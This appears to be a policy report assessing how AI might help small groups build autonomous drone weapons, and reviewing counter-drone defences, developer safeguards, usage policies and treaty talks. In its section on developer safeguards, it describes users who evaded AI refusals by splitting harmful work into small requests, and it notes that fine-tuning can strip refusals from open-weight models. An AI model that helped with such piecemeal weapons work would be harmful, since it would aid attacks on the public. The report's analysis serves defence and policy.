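The alleged White House plot began to unravel when the mother of a 19-year-old in Ohio told local police that her son had been buying weapons and talking to worrying people online, Reuters reported. His phone led the FBI to a chat group of roughly 19 members. He told officers that he had never met the others and did not know their names, according to NDTV, but investigators could still trace them through phone data and messages.

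Large projects give other people more chances to notice something. Call each of these an exposure, whether it is a new recruit, a purchase or a test flight. If each exposure carries the same probability *p* of discovery, and the exposures are independent, a project with *n* exposures stays hidden with this probability:

P(stays hidden) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Exposures | Hidden if each carries a 1% risk | Hidden if each carries a 2% risk |
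|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 67% |
| 150 | 22% | 5% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% |

In an invented example where each exposure has a 1 per cent chance of leading to discovery, a project with 300 exposures stays hidden about 5 per cent of the time, and one with 150 about 22 per cent. Halving the exposures makes the project more than four times as likely to stay hidden. Replacing people with software could therefore help a group by reducing its exposures, even if the group learns nothing new from the software.

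But software can remove only some of the exposures. Suppose that 200 of the 300 are purchases, deliveries and flights, and the other 100 come from recruiting and working with people. If software removes half of the contacts with people, 250 exposures remain, and the chance that the project stays hidden rises from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent. To get down to 150, the group would also have to cut its purchases and test flights, but it needs more of these as it builds more weapons.

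The result depends heavily on the unrealistic assumption that each exposure is independent and equally risky. Careful groups take a smaller risk each time. Suppose half of all groups are careful and run a 0.2 per cent risk at each exposure, while the other half are careless and run a 1.8 per cent risk, so that the average is still 1 per cent. After 300 exposures, about 55 per cent of the careful groups and fewer than 1 per cent of the careless ones remain hidden. Overall, about 28 per cent stay hidden, compared with 5 per cent in the table. Failures also come in clusters, because once the police have one member's phone, the others are far more likely to be caught.

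Using AI can itself expose a group. Companies can monitor the models they host, which is how Anthropic found the Russian freelancers. In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter and found ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but found no imminent plot. Broekaert and Clarke found an Islamic State supporter recommending models that run on a person's own computer, because companies might report users to the authorities.

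The police can use AI too, and Byman and Subrahmanian expect it to help them spot suspicious purchases, follow money and connect scattered information. If this doubled the chance of detection at each exposure to 2 per cent, it would cancel the benefit of halving the number of exposures and return the project's chance of staying hidden to about 5 per cent. But such surveillance also flags innocent people, since very few of those who buy drones or read extremist material are planning an attack.

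AI probably makes secrecy a little easier now for groups that can use it in place of a programmer or an adviser, and could make it easier still if software takes over more of the work. Of the barriers these groups face, secrecy is also the one where AI can most help the people trying to stop them.

### The sceptics' case

Terrorism scholars mostly expect slow change. Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative organisations that prefer cheap, reliable methods, because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and can expose the people involved. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Many attacks fail because the attackers are inexperienced, panic or get the logistics wrong, and Byman and Subrahmanian think AI cannot fix these problems. They also say that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure",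 meaning trust, money, discipline and experience.

Past cases suggest that expertise or manpower alone does not guarantee mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons. The FBI concluded that a US government biological weapons researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Fifteen years later, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed about ten times as many in Orlando. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters but made only low-concentration mustard gas.

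Broekaert and Clarke looked for signs of change in what Islamic State supporters say to each other. Some supporters had suggested using chatbots to write code for armed drones. The researchers saw no finished code, but could not rule out that people had shared it privately. The guides to AI in the magazine of the group's Afghan branch showed a shallow understanding, and one suggested asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke expect Islamic State branches to adopt some of the AI-assisted navigation used in the war in Ukraine, but not to match Ukraine's systems. They think terrorists may decide that simple exploding drones are more efficient.

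These arguments are convincing about the typical terrorist group, but one unusual group would be enough to carry out a mass killing. Evidence about typical groups would not reveal a cult with Aum's money and patience. Aum kept experimenting after repeated failures that, by the sceptics' reasoning, should have discouraged it. Islamic State chat rooms are also unlikely to contain evidence of a secretive sect or a team of disillusioned engineers.

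Past forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated the threat from terrorist drones. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, an early writer on terrorism and AI, admitted that he and other analysts had dismissed warnings about drones because they imagined terrorists trying to copy large American ones. The Islamic State used small commercial drones instead. In 2017, the FBI's director told the Senate that terrorist drones were an "imminent" threat to American cities, but nearly nine years later the alleged White House plotters apparently had one drone.

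### Skills from Ukraine and help from states

One answer to the sceptics is that a group can learn from people who already have the skills. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that war zones spread the tacit knowledge that manuals and chatbots lack, such as how to keep a weapon working when the enemy is trying to stop it. Ukraine has trained very large numbers of drone pilots and technicians. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, it emerged in July 2025 that Mexico's intelligence service had warned Ukraine that cartel members were joining its International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn about drones.

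Mexican cartels show how fast a group can adopt drones. Kempkey and colleagues count 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. But this growth came before the reports of infiltration, so the figures can't be evidence that the training in Ukraine caused it. The cartels also have far more money than a typical terrorist cell, and frequent attacks don't necessarily kill people on a mass scale.

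The three authors judge it likely that such transfers will make attempts at catastrophic terrorism more successful in the near term, and highly likely as AI advances. They are less sure that the attacks will become more severe, calling this a "realistic possibility", which means roughly 40 to 50 per cent on the British government scale they use. These probabilities cover whether the risk will rise at all, not how far. They also stress that human skill, not knowledge of AI, is what has spread from war zones so far. For a small group, one veteran might help more than a chatbot with testing and repair, but would also be another recruit who could reveal the plot.

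A state sponsor could remove several barriers at once by supplying finished weapons, because the group would not have to develop or manufacture them or find explosives. The Houthis' long-range drones depend on this kind of help. A group with such a sponsor is no longer a small group acting alone, but the harm to its victims is much the same.

State sponsors have reasons to limit the help they give. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that states such as Iran generally prefer limited, deniable attacks, because a massacre could provoke a military attack by a stronger country. A sponsor might also worry about what the group would do with an advanced system. The two scholars therefore expect states to use AI to help the groups they sponsor mainly with propaganda, cyberattacks and support for particular operations. The argument is strong for sponsors that expect investigators to identify them, but weaker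 for a state that is already at war and has less to lose. Byman and Subrahmanian note that Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel gives it many incentives to consider terrorism.

Clients can also pass weapons on. The armed drones that Puntland intercepted came from the Houthis, and Iran may have had no say. A sponsor that is careful about its clients has much less control over whom they supply. The known transfer so far involved five commercial drones, and sending thousands would be much harder to hide.

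### Agents that do the organising

The counterargument that would matter most is that AI might do the organising itself. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, could plan purchases, keep schedules, manage accounts and tell each person what to do next. Building networks of armed proxies has taken decades of training, supply and funding, and Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could shorten this. They are less confident in this than in their other arguments about terrorism, because nobody has yet seen AI enable coordination between groups that was impossible without it.

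Terrorist leaders need to communicate with their members to plan efficiently, but the police may intercept any message, and security precautions take time away from planning. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro calls this the terrorist's dilemma. The Islamic State used to have "virtual planners", members who coached attackers online. Broekaert and Clarke suggest that if a chatbot takes over that role, the attacker can get advice without contacting the organisation.

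The White House case gives a rough idea of how much this could help. The alleged plotters sorted their recruits into tiers, assigned them roles, and did most of their talking in chat groups of strangers. An agent could have done some of that work with fewer people, and fewer relatives might then have noticed something. But the mother in Ohio was also worried about the weapons her son had bought, and an agent would not have hidden those or built the drones.

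## Defending people against autonomous drones

If a small group built and launched thousands of weapons, defenders could still try to stop them with counter-drone defences, the equipment and procedures that detect, jam, catch or destroy hostile drones. Defenders have little time to notice a drone, work out what it is, decide whether to act and stop it. Officials protecting the 2026 football World Cup in the United States expected to have roughly 90 seconds to decide after detecting a drone, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026).

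### Detecting a drone and deciding what to do

Many defences detect a drone by the radio signals it exchanges with its pilot. A drone controlled by its onboard computer may send no such signals. Radar, cameras, heat sensors and microphones still work against it because they detect the drone itself, but Choussat points out that radar has trouble telling a very small drone from a bird. Idan writes in *The next drone threat won’t look like the last* that conventional sensors often perform poorly in cities, though the column appeared alongside a promotion for a counter-drone product.

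Ukraine feeds data from radar, microphones and reconnaissance drones into a single picture that all its air-defence units share, according to Donald Hill's *Україна вибудовує нову оборону від дронів*. Detection is still a bottleneck. "We just need better radar," a Ukrainian commander known as Phoenix says in C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026).

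Identification is harder in peacetime, when most drones in the sky are harmless. PERF's *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026) describes cameras at American football stadiums that turn automatically towards any drone the sensors detect, so that staff can judge its size and what it might be carrying. But DRONELIFE (2026) argues that security staff have to treat every unauthorised drone as a threat once it is in protected airspace, because by then they cannot determine the operator's intent.

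Someone then has to decide whether to bring the drone down, because it may injure people below when it falls. A crew could make that judgement for one drone in 90 seconds, but not for each of several hundred. Against a swarm, commanders would probably have to authorise in advance that the defences attack anything in a given area.

### Stopping it

Electronic defences interfere with the radio signals a drone receives. Jamming drowns out the pilot's commands, and other equipment disrupts or imitates satellite navigation signals. One system at the World Cup could take over a drone's control link and land it at a chosen spot. These methods are mostly ineffective against a weapon that navigates by camera and makes its decisions on board. Choussat calls radio jamming the most important anti-drone tool of the war in Ukraine, but drones that pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable have already made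 it less effective. Idan cites industry reports that such drones make up 30 to 50 per cent of those in some front-line units.

Physical defences can stop a drone whether or not it is autonomous. They include guns, missiles, nets, lasers, microwave weapons and interceptor drones, which chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. Most Ukrainian interceptors still have human pilots. Phoenix said that AI features are nice but "sometimes they just aren't working". Defenders using interceptors therefore still need their own radio links and trained crews.

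Physical defences are awkward to use above a crowd because debris can fall on people. For the World Cup, the only physical interceptor CSIS could identify from public information catches a drone in a net and tows it away. In Kharkiv, about 25 miles from the Russian border, the authorities have put netting around many public areas.

### What it costs

Missiles cost far more than the drones they destroy. The table compares the price of one shot with the prices of a long-range Shahed, which costs Russia as little as $35,000, and a small drone, assumed earlier to cost $500. The higher interceptor price comes from C4ISRNET and the lower one from Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026).

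| Defence | Price of one shot | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed | Compared with a $500 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | Over $3 million | About 85 times as much | At least 6,000 times as much |
| NASAMS missile | About $1 million | About 29 times as much | 2,000 times as much |
| Interceptor drone, higher estimate | $3,000–5,000 | 9–14% of the price | 6–10 times as much |
| Interceptor drone, lower estimate | $1,000–2,000 | 3–6% of the price | 2–4 times as much |

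Some interceptors miss. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026) puts their success rate above 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the higher cost estimate works out at about $5,000 to $8,300 for each drone stopped. But C4ISRNET also reports that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, or about one for every four sorties. The two rates may measure different things, since a crew that finds no target can sometimes bring its interceptor home.

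On either figure, interceptors are cheap compared with a Shahed but expensive compared with a $500 drone. A weapon that could find people by itself would probably cost more than $500, which would narrow the gap between its cost and the interceptor's.

Jammers, nets and lasers cost little for each drone they stop. The main costs are buying equipment and paying crews, and these grow with the area to be covered. Kansas City received $14 million in federal money for the World Cup, and its police acquired sensors and radio guns that can force a drone to land. In roughly the first week of the tournament, authorities detected 22 drones and seized 16, according to Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup* (2026).

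### How many get through

Ukraine has the best measurements of how well these defences work. The figures for 2025 and summer 2026 come from the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) and its review of 2025. The other figures come from the Ukrainian General Staff, as reported in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, and in Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026).

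| Period | Russian drones counted | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Long-range | 98% |
| October 2025 | Long-range | 80% |
| June 2026 | Long-range | 90.1% |
| July 2026 | Long-range | 86.8% |
| October 2026 | Shahed types (89% of conventional, 66% of jet-powered) | 75% |
| 29 October–4 November 2026 | Lancet and Molniya attack drones near the front | 91% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Shahed types and decoys (77.4% of jet-powered, 91% of the rest) | 83% |

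Interception rates rise and fall because both sides keep changing their equipment. Ukraine's defences improved through spring 2026 as it used more interceptors. Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began shooting down a smaller share of all drones, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026). Even the small fall in July, from 90.1 to 86.8 per cent, meant that about a third more of the drones got through, and the foundation counted 160 additional hits on infrastructure.

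Some of these figures probably overstate how well the defence worked. The November total includes decoys, and it counts drones that electronic interference sent astray as well as those that Ukraine shot down. The General Staff also did not say how its forces stopped the Lancets and Molniyas. If jamming stopped many of them, the 91 per cent rate would be too high for drones that make their own decisions on board. Even with 91 per cent stopped, more than 700 Lancets and Molniyas got through in one week.

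Even an imperfect defence makes mass killing much harder. In the earlier illustration, if defenders stopped 90 per cent of the weapons, killing 1,000 people would take 80,000 weapons instead of 8,000. This assumes the defence works as well against thousands of drones at once as against a few, which is unlikely.

### Whether anyone can defend a city

Choussat argues that states can protect particular places, such as military bases and political offices, but not everyone who lives in a city. Cities are open enough to leave people exposed, but their buildings block the clear line of sight that most defences need. Defenders also have to install these defences before an attack.

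Hill reports that Ukraine's Tryzub laser, which is finishing front-line trials, can hit small drones at up to 900 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 2.5 square kilometres. Kyiv covers about 840 square kilometres, so protecting the whole city would take at least 330 lasers, even if no building ever blocked a beam. Ukraine intends to use the laser to protect infrastructure and other sites.

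Interceptor drones are the best evidence against Choussat's argument, because they can chase an attacker across a wide area. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said they accounted for more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds brought down over Kyiv in February 2026. Choussat wrote in July that defenders usually reserve physical interception for expensive drones with fixed flight paths and treat it as a last resort against small ones. Figures from the front suggest that Ukraine now stops most of the smaller attack drones too, though perhaps by other means.

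But Shaheds usually fly a long way before they reach Kyiv, which gives crews time to find them. Small drones launched inside a city might give crews only a minute or two to respond. Places closer to the front get less warning, and Good Morning America reports that both armies use short-range drones against populated areas there. The UN mission in Ukraine found that 72 per cent of the civilian casualties it recorded in August 2025 occurred near the front line. That figure includes casualties from other weapons, so it doesn't measure how well defences against small drones work.

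Few cities at peace have a defence comparable to Ukraine's, which also took years to build and depended as much on experience as on equipment. According to Hill, 170 of more than 300 interceptor crews shot down nothing in 2025, mainly because many were new and lacked both training and equipment. A pilot can need six months to become effective.

The number of drones is also a problem. If 60 per cent of interceptor flights succeeded, defenders would need about 13,300 flights to stop 8,000 drones. That is more than twice as many as Ukraine flew in the whole of February, and defenders would have to fly them over one city, possibly within minutes. Microwave weapons might stop many drones at once, but they too need a clear line of sight.

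The 2026 World Cup tested US authorities' ability to protect sites from drones. They imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions and seized more than 700 drones across 11 host cities, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). The FBI detected more than 1,600, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026). No attack took place, but CSIS noted during the tournament that the defences had faced only hobbyists. Ground teams were also there to find the pilots, as they are at American football games, but an autonomous weapon may have no pilot nearby.

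### Who may bring down a drone in the United States

Until recently, most American police could not legally use this equipment. Jamming a drone, taking over its controls or shooting it down may break federal laws on communications, hacking and the destruction of aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). In 2018 Congress exempted the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security from some of these laws so they could protect certain facilities. CSIS reports that stadiums and other venues have since asked for federal help 121,000 times and received it 77 times.

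CSIS writes that no state or local officer could legally bring down a drone before December 2025. But according to Defense Daily, an earlier report by the Police Executive Research Forum advised that local police could do so in "exigent circumstances" such as a terrorist attack.

The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 gave trained state and local officers the power to stop drones, and an interim rule set out the details in July 2026. Officers can qualify online to detect and track drones. To bring one down, they must complete a two-week residential course at the FBI's training centre and use approved equipment. Their agency must approve a plan for the operation and notify the federal authorities in advance. The officers must also have grounds to believe there is a credible threat, and respond in proportion to it.

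These conditions are easier to meet at a football match than in a surprise attack on a shopping street. By 1 July 2026 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. PERF says each class takes at most 16 people, so even back-to-back classes all year would train only about 400. Most places would therefore have nobody qualified to respond.

### The police warning and its critics

*A Clear and Present Danger*, published in September 2026 by the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a Washington think tank, warns police chiefs about malicious drones and advises them on how to prepare. *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that PERF drew on a meeting of roughly 150 police executives, officials and industry representatives, and on questionnaires from 269 police agencies. PERF's director, Chuck Wexler, compared the danger to the "failure of imagination" before the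 attacks of 11 September 2001.

The study's figures mostly show how often people break the rules. The National Football League counted 2,800 drone incursions around its stadiums in the 2025 season, and New York's police reported about 23,000 illegal flights a month. New York bans almost all flights without a permit, so its total includes people filming from their own roofs. A deputy chief told PERF's meeting in May that the New York figure was for June and July, when more people are likely to fly drones than in winter. An FBI official told the same meeting that about 99.5 per cent of the people the bureau encounters are "careless and clueless".

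PERF found no reports that anyone had armed the drones seized at the World Cup, and it acknowledges that the United States has not had even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere. The study has little on AI beyond Wexler's observation that some drones in Ukraine now fly with little or no signal to intercept. Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police forces, supports the series in which the study appeared. This is a reason to check the study's recommendations on buying technology, though its figures come from the police and the league.

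Critics worry that such warnings teach people to fear the sky and accept more surveillance. They can point to late 2024, when New Jersey residents reported large numbers of mysterious drones. Daskal (2025), who held almost daily meetings on the federal response, told the Senate that investigators found no evidence of malicious activity and that many of the supposed drones were aircraft and helicopters flying lawfully. But he also complained that the government lacked the powers and resources to respond properly. A piece in Lawfare went further, warning that the country was not "even remotely prepared" for a drone attack or the panic that would follow.

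Concern about surveillance is well founded, because detecting a drone by radio can mean intercepting private communications. The interim rule forbids police to use their new powers "solely" to monitor or disrupt people exercising their First Amendment rights, so police could still do this in an operation that also has another purpose. The government is still taking comments on how long police may keep the data. Intercepting signals is also the least useful way to detect autonomous weapons. Radar would work better and reveals less about people on the ground, though cameras can be at least as intrusive as interception.

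PERF's numbers are therefore poor evidence that many people want to attack crowds with drones, but better evidence that a hostile drone would be hard to pick out among thousands of harmless ones.

### What the cost balance means for a small group

The price of each shot matters most in a long war. Russia makes about 5,800 Shahed-type drones a month, according to Defence24, so a defender who used a $3 million missile on each one would soon run out of missiles and money. A small group cannot exhaust a rich state this way. Stopping the 8,000 drones that a group might buy for $4 million could take interceptors costing $40 million to $67 million. That is at least ten times the price of the drones, but far less than the $500 million that Congress has provided for counter-drone equipment.

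A small group can choose where to attack, while defenders have to prepare everywhere in advance. According to CSIS, Missouri's counter-drone equipment for the World Cup cost $14.2 million. Buying the same equipment for 300 American cities would cost about $4.3 billion, not counting crews and upkeep. It would still protect mainly stadiums and other chosen sites, so a group could attack an unprotected place such as a street market instead.

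Russia learns about Ukraine's defences from each wave of drones it loses, but a small group cannot easily test a city's defences without exposing itself. A well-prepared site might stop most of an attack by 50 drones, though stopping all of them would take about 83 interceptors at a 60 per cent success rate. No city has shown that it could stop thousands of drones at once, so protection against an attack that large depends mostly on preventing the group from getting the weapons.

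## Limiting access to models, materials and weapons

A small group can build autonomous weapons from software, parts and explosives, or obtain finished ones that a state has made. AI companies, sellers and governments can each cut off part of that supply. Russell doubts that anyone can cut off the software for long. He expects that once someone has adapted civilian drone software for killing, copies will spread around the world, so he would rather limit the drones themselves. But a group that finds code written for another drone still has to adapt it to its own drone, and may want a frontier model's help.

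### How developers try to stop misuse

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that check what people ask and what the model answers, and block text that looks dangerous. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations. If they find one, they can ban the user and warn the authorities or other developers.

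Openly malicious requests are the easiest to stop. In a case involving malicious software, Anthropic found that Claude had refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian user, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small requests. The weapons developers Anthropic caught in 2026 had also divided up their work. The Government Accountability Office's test of four chatbots showed that other companies have similar trouble.

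Small engineering requests are hard to judge because they often contain no sign of their purpose. Software that keeps an aircraft steady in the wind is as useful to a farmer surveying crops as to someone building a weapon. Asking users what the software is for helps only if they tell the truth.

The rarity of weapons projects makes them harder to screen for. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests about drone software come from people building weapons, and that a classifier flags 30 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 requests, only 30 of them correctly. A company that blocked every flagged request would mostly block innocent people, and would still miss 70 of the 100 requests from people building weapons.

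Reviewing whole accounts works much better. Suppose each project involves 20 requests, so that there are five weapons projects among 50,000, and staff review only accounts with at least three flags. If the flags were independent, staff would review about 55 accounts, including nearly all of the weapons projects. In practice, someone who builds racing drones may set off the same alarm repeatedly, so staff would review more innocent accounts than this, but probably still far fewer than 10,000.

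This advantage depends on knowing which requests belong together. A company sees only its own users' requests, so it can miss a project that also relies on other companies' models. Anthropic shared information about such cases with its competitors. Routine sharing would strengthen account monitoring, but more companies would then hold records of people's private requests.

More basically, bans can't take back work a model has already done. Anthropic banned a user who was building a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the platform was already running on local computers with another AI model. The weapons cell in Yemen likewise kept its simulation software.

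Reporting suspicious users to the authorities could do more than a company can do alone, because the police can search a workshop. But companies have a lot of discretion over when to report. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies commit the companies to reporting child sexual abuse material but contain no similar commitment for weapons. Anthropic says it shared information from the weapons cases with public and private partners "as appropriate". A legal duty to report credible plans for mass killing would make reporting more predictable. It would have to be worded narrowly, or companies might protect themselves by reporting every hobbyist whose work triggered an alarm.

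### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI both ban help with conventional weapons as well as biological and chemical ones. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the more detailed. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the current version, in force since 12 November, draws on misuse the company saw over the past year, including in weapons development. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, covers all these weapons in one line.

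| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons | Bans designing, making or testing them, and writing software for targeting or firing them | Bans developing, buying or using them |
| Autonomous weapons | Bans putting weapons on drones or any other unmanned or autonomous platform | Does not name them in its general ban on weapons |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Bans them separately, and also bans altering agents to make them more harmful | Covers them in the same line as conventional weapons |
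| Governments | May agree different limits with some government customers | Reviews national security uses and may grant exceptions |

Restrictions on drones and pathogens differ mostly in how they are enforced. Anthropic used to aim its biological safeguards mainly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, because tests showed that its models were far from able to help experts. It is no longer sure of this, so some recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, restrict answers to a wide range of biological questions that honest researchers also ask. Scientists can apply for fuller access through a verification programme. Anthropic has also recently added classifiers to detect work on conventional weapons and high-yield explosives, but it gave no figures for how well they work.

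OpenAI makes a similar distinction outside its usage policy. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for handling severe risks, tracked biological and chemical capabilities but had no category for conventional weapons.

There are good reasons to be stricter about biology than about drones. Unlike a drone, a pathogen can spread by itself, and broad restrictions on drone software would inconvenience far more people. A verification programme for drone engineers might help, but it would need a way to verify students and hobbyists who have no employer to vouch for them.

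The exceptions for governments make the bans stricter for a small group than for an army. OpenAI (2026) says its agreement with the US Department of War rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and that technical limits and embedded staff will help enforce this. That restriction is narrower than OpenAI's ban on weapons development by ordinary users.

Anthropic also has a new rule for machines that Claude controls without human approval. If Claude flies a drone this way where people may be present, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. This should help prevent accidents, but it does little against an attacker, who would ignore the rule and whose weapon would run its own software without contacting Anthropic.

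### Models that anyone can download

When a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't monitor its requests or cut off its access. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone who has the parameters can train it further, which may remove the refusals.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. If that gap also applied to weapons engineering, safeguards on closed models would keep a new ability from a determined group for about four months. The gap may be wider for some tasks, as it seemed to be in Anthropic's tests of models on drone guidance. A delay is still useful if defenders use it to prepare. Many groups are also not that determined, and some will use whichever chatbot they already know and may get caught.

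The main argument for restricting open-weight releases is that they are irreversible. If a closed model turns out to be dangerously good at weapons engineering, its developer can add a safeguard the same day, but anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without the safeguard.

The arguments against restriction are also strong. Open weights let researchers examine models that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, and let hospitals or police forces use AI without sending private data to a supplier. They also make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. A ban in one country would have limited effect, because several of the best open-weight models come from China. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models, but found too little evidence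 to justify restricting them.

Access to models can be limited without a ban. Developers could test a model's ability to help build weapons before release and hold back the strongest versions until defenders have time to respond. The largest models also need expensive computers, which a small group might have to rent, so rental companies could check their customers.

Developers can leave some specialised biology research out of a model's training data. This would work less well for drones, because drone software relies on general programming and control engineering, and a model without those skills would be useless for much ordinary work.

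The risk from drones is by itself a fairly weak reason to restrict open-weight models, because manufacturing is probably a bigger barrier than software. The case would be stronger if AI began to do the physical work or most of the organising. Biological misuse is a better reason for restrictions today, and limits adopted for that reason would probably cover the same models.

### Explosives and drone parts

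Governments control explosives closely because they are dangerous in themselves and few people have a lawful need for them, which makes licensing practical. American buyers need a federal licence or permit. The European Union also restricts some chemicals that people could use to make explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

Controls on materials and weapons matter more for larger attacks, because a group that wants 8,000 armed drones needs explosives for all of them. They work badly in war zones and wherever soldiers or officials sell from government stocks. Better guarding and record-keeping at military depots would help, as would training shop staff to recognise unusual orders.

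Drone parts are much harder to control because most are ordinary consumer goods. Film crews, farmers, surveyors and hobbyists buy them, and many are also used in other products. Requiring a licence for every part would burden millions of people to catch the few who might misuse them.

Registration is a lighter measure, and the United States requires it for most drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Most of these must also broadcast an identifying signal in flight. An attacker can choose not to register, so the main benefit is indirect. Police who can quickly identify careless but harmless pilots have more time for drones they can't identify.

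Russell wants manufacturers of civilian drones to check who their customers are, build in a switch that can disable the drone, and use geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of certain areas. He cites two precedents. Nuclear regulators limit how much uranium a person may own, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention check that factories don't divert industrial chemicals into weapons.

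Geofencing helps against careless pilots and attackers who use unmodified drones, but not against drones built from parts. It also depends on manufacturers choosing to keep it. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped blocking flights into restricted areas in the United States and began showing pilots a warning instead. A disabling switch is similarly weak against home-built drones, and a criminal who learned to trigger it could bring down lawful drones over a crowd.

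Purchase reporting is more promising, at least against very large attacks. Russell suggests that intelligence agencies watch for people who accumulate parts in large quantities or set up assembly lines. If sellers had to report anyone who bought 100 or more drones in a year, a group that wanted 8,000 without triggering a report would need at least 81 buyers, each of whom could attract attention or talk. Buying 20 drones for an assassination or a small massacre would not trigger a report.

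Few civilian customers buy drones by the thousand. Light-show companies do, but there aren't many of them, and they could register. Russell's nuclear and chemical precedents are therefore more convincing for bulk orders than for drones in general. Reporting would be less effective for parts, because the same component may go into thousands of unrelated products.

It would also need cooperation between countries, especially from China, which makes most of the world's consumer drones. China restricted exports of some drones and parts in September 2023, but both armies in Ukraine have kept using Chinese parts in huge numbers. Armies have money and front companies that a small group lacks, so the same controls might work better against a sect than against Russia. The Moscow procurement manager in Anthropic's report shows how AI could make the controls less effective even against small groups,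 since his requests looked ordinary even to Anthropic, and a seller would see only one order.

### The talks in Geneva

Controls on models and parts are meant to stop a group from building weapons, while a treaty on autonomous weapons would mainly affect the weapons that states make. The main forum for negotiating one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980. Its protocols limit mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and many governments want a new protocol for autonomous weapons.

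The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Its members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A News reports that the expert group can recommend whether the accord should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban, called the mandate "watered-down".

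The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). Ukraine depends heavily on drones, but the site lists it among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

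According to advocacy groups, Russia did the most to hold up the talks, and the United States also opposed binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel as an opponent. All three make weapons that a treaty could restrict. China has taken a position between the two sides. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Such a ban would let a country build an arsenal while promising not to use it.

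The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that directly target people, and restrict all others. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warned before the conference that such weapons were already in use and spreading fast. In a working paper, the ICRC told the experts that their draft was a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. After the conference, it said that states had missed an opportunity.

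The ban on targeting people is the part most relevant to small groups, since a weapon that recognises only radars or warships would be of little use for a massacre. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

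States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the consensus process, as they did for landmines in 1997. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, backed a call for negotiations. But without Russia, the United States and Israel, a treaty would not cover some of the states whose weapons matter most. Negotiating by consensus might bring them in, but with weaker rules.

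Either way would take time. States adopted the convention's protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. At that pace, a protocol adopted in 2028 would bind its first members around 2031.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. It binds every UN member, including countries that have not joined the weapons treaties. States must not help non-state groups get these weapons, and they must pass and enforce laws against private attempts to make, acquire or use them. They must also secure the relevant materials and control exports.

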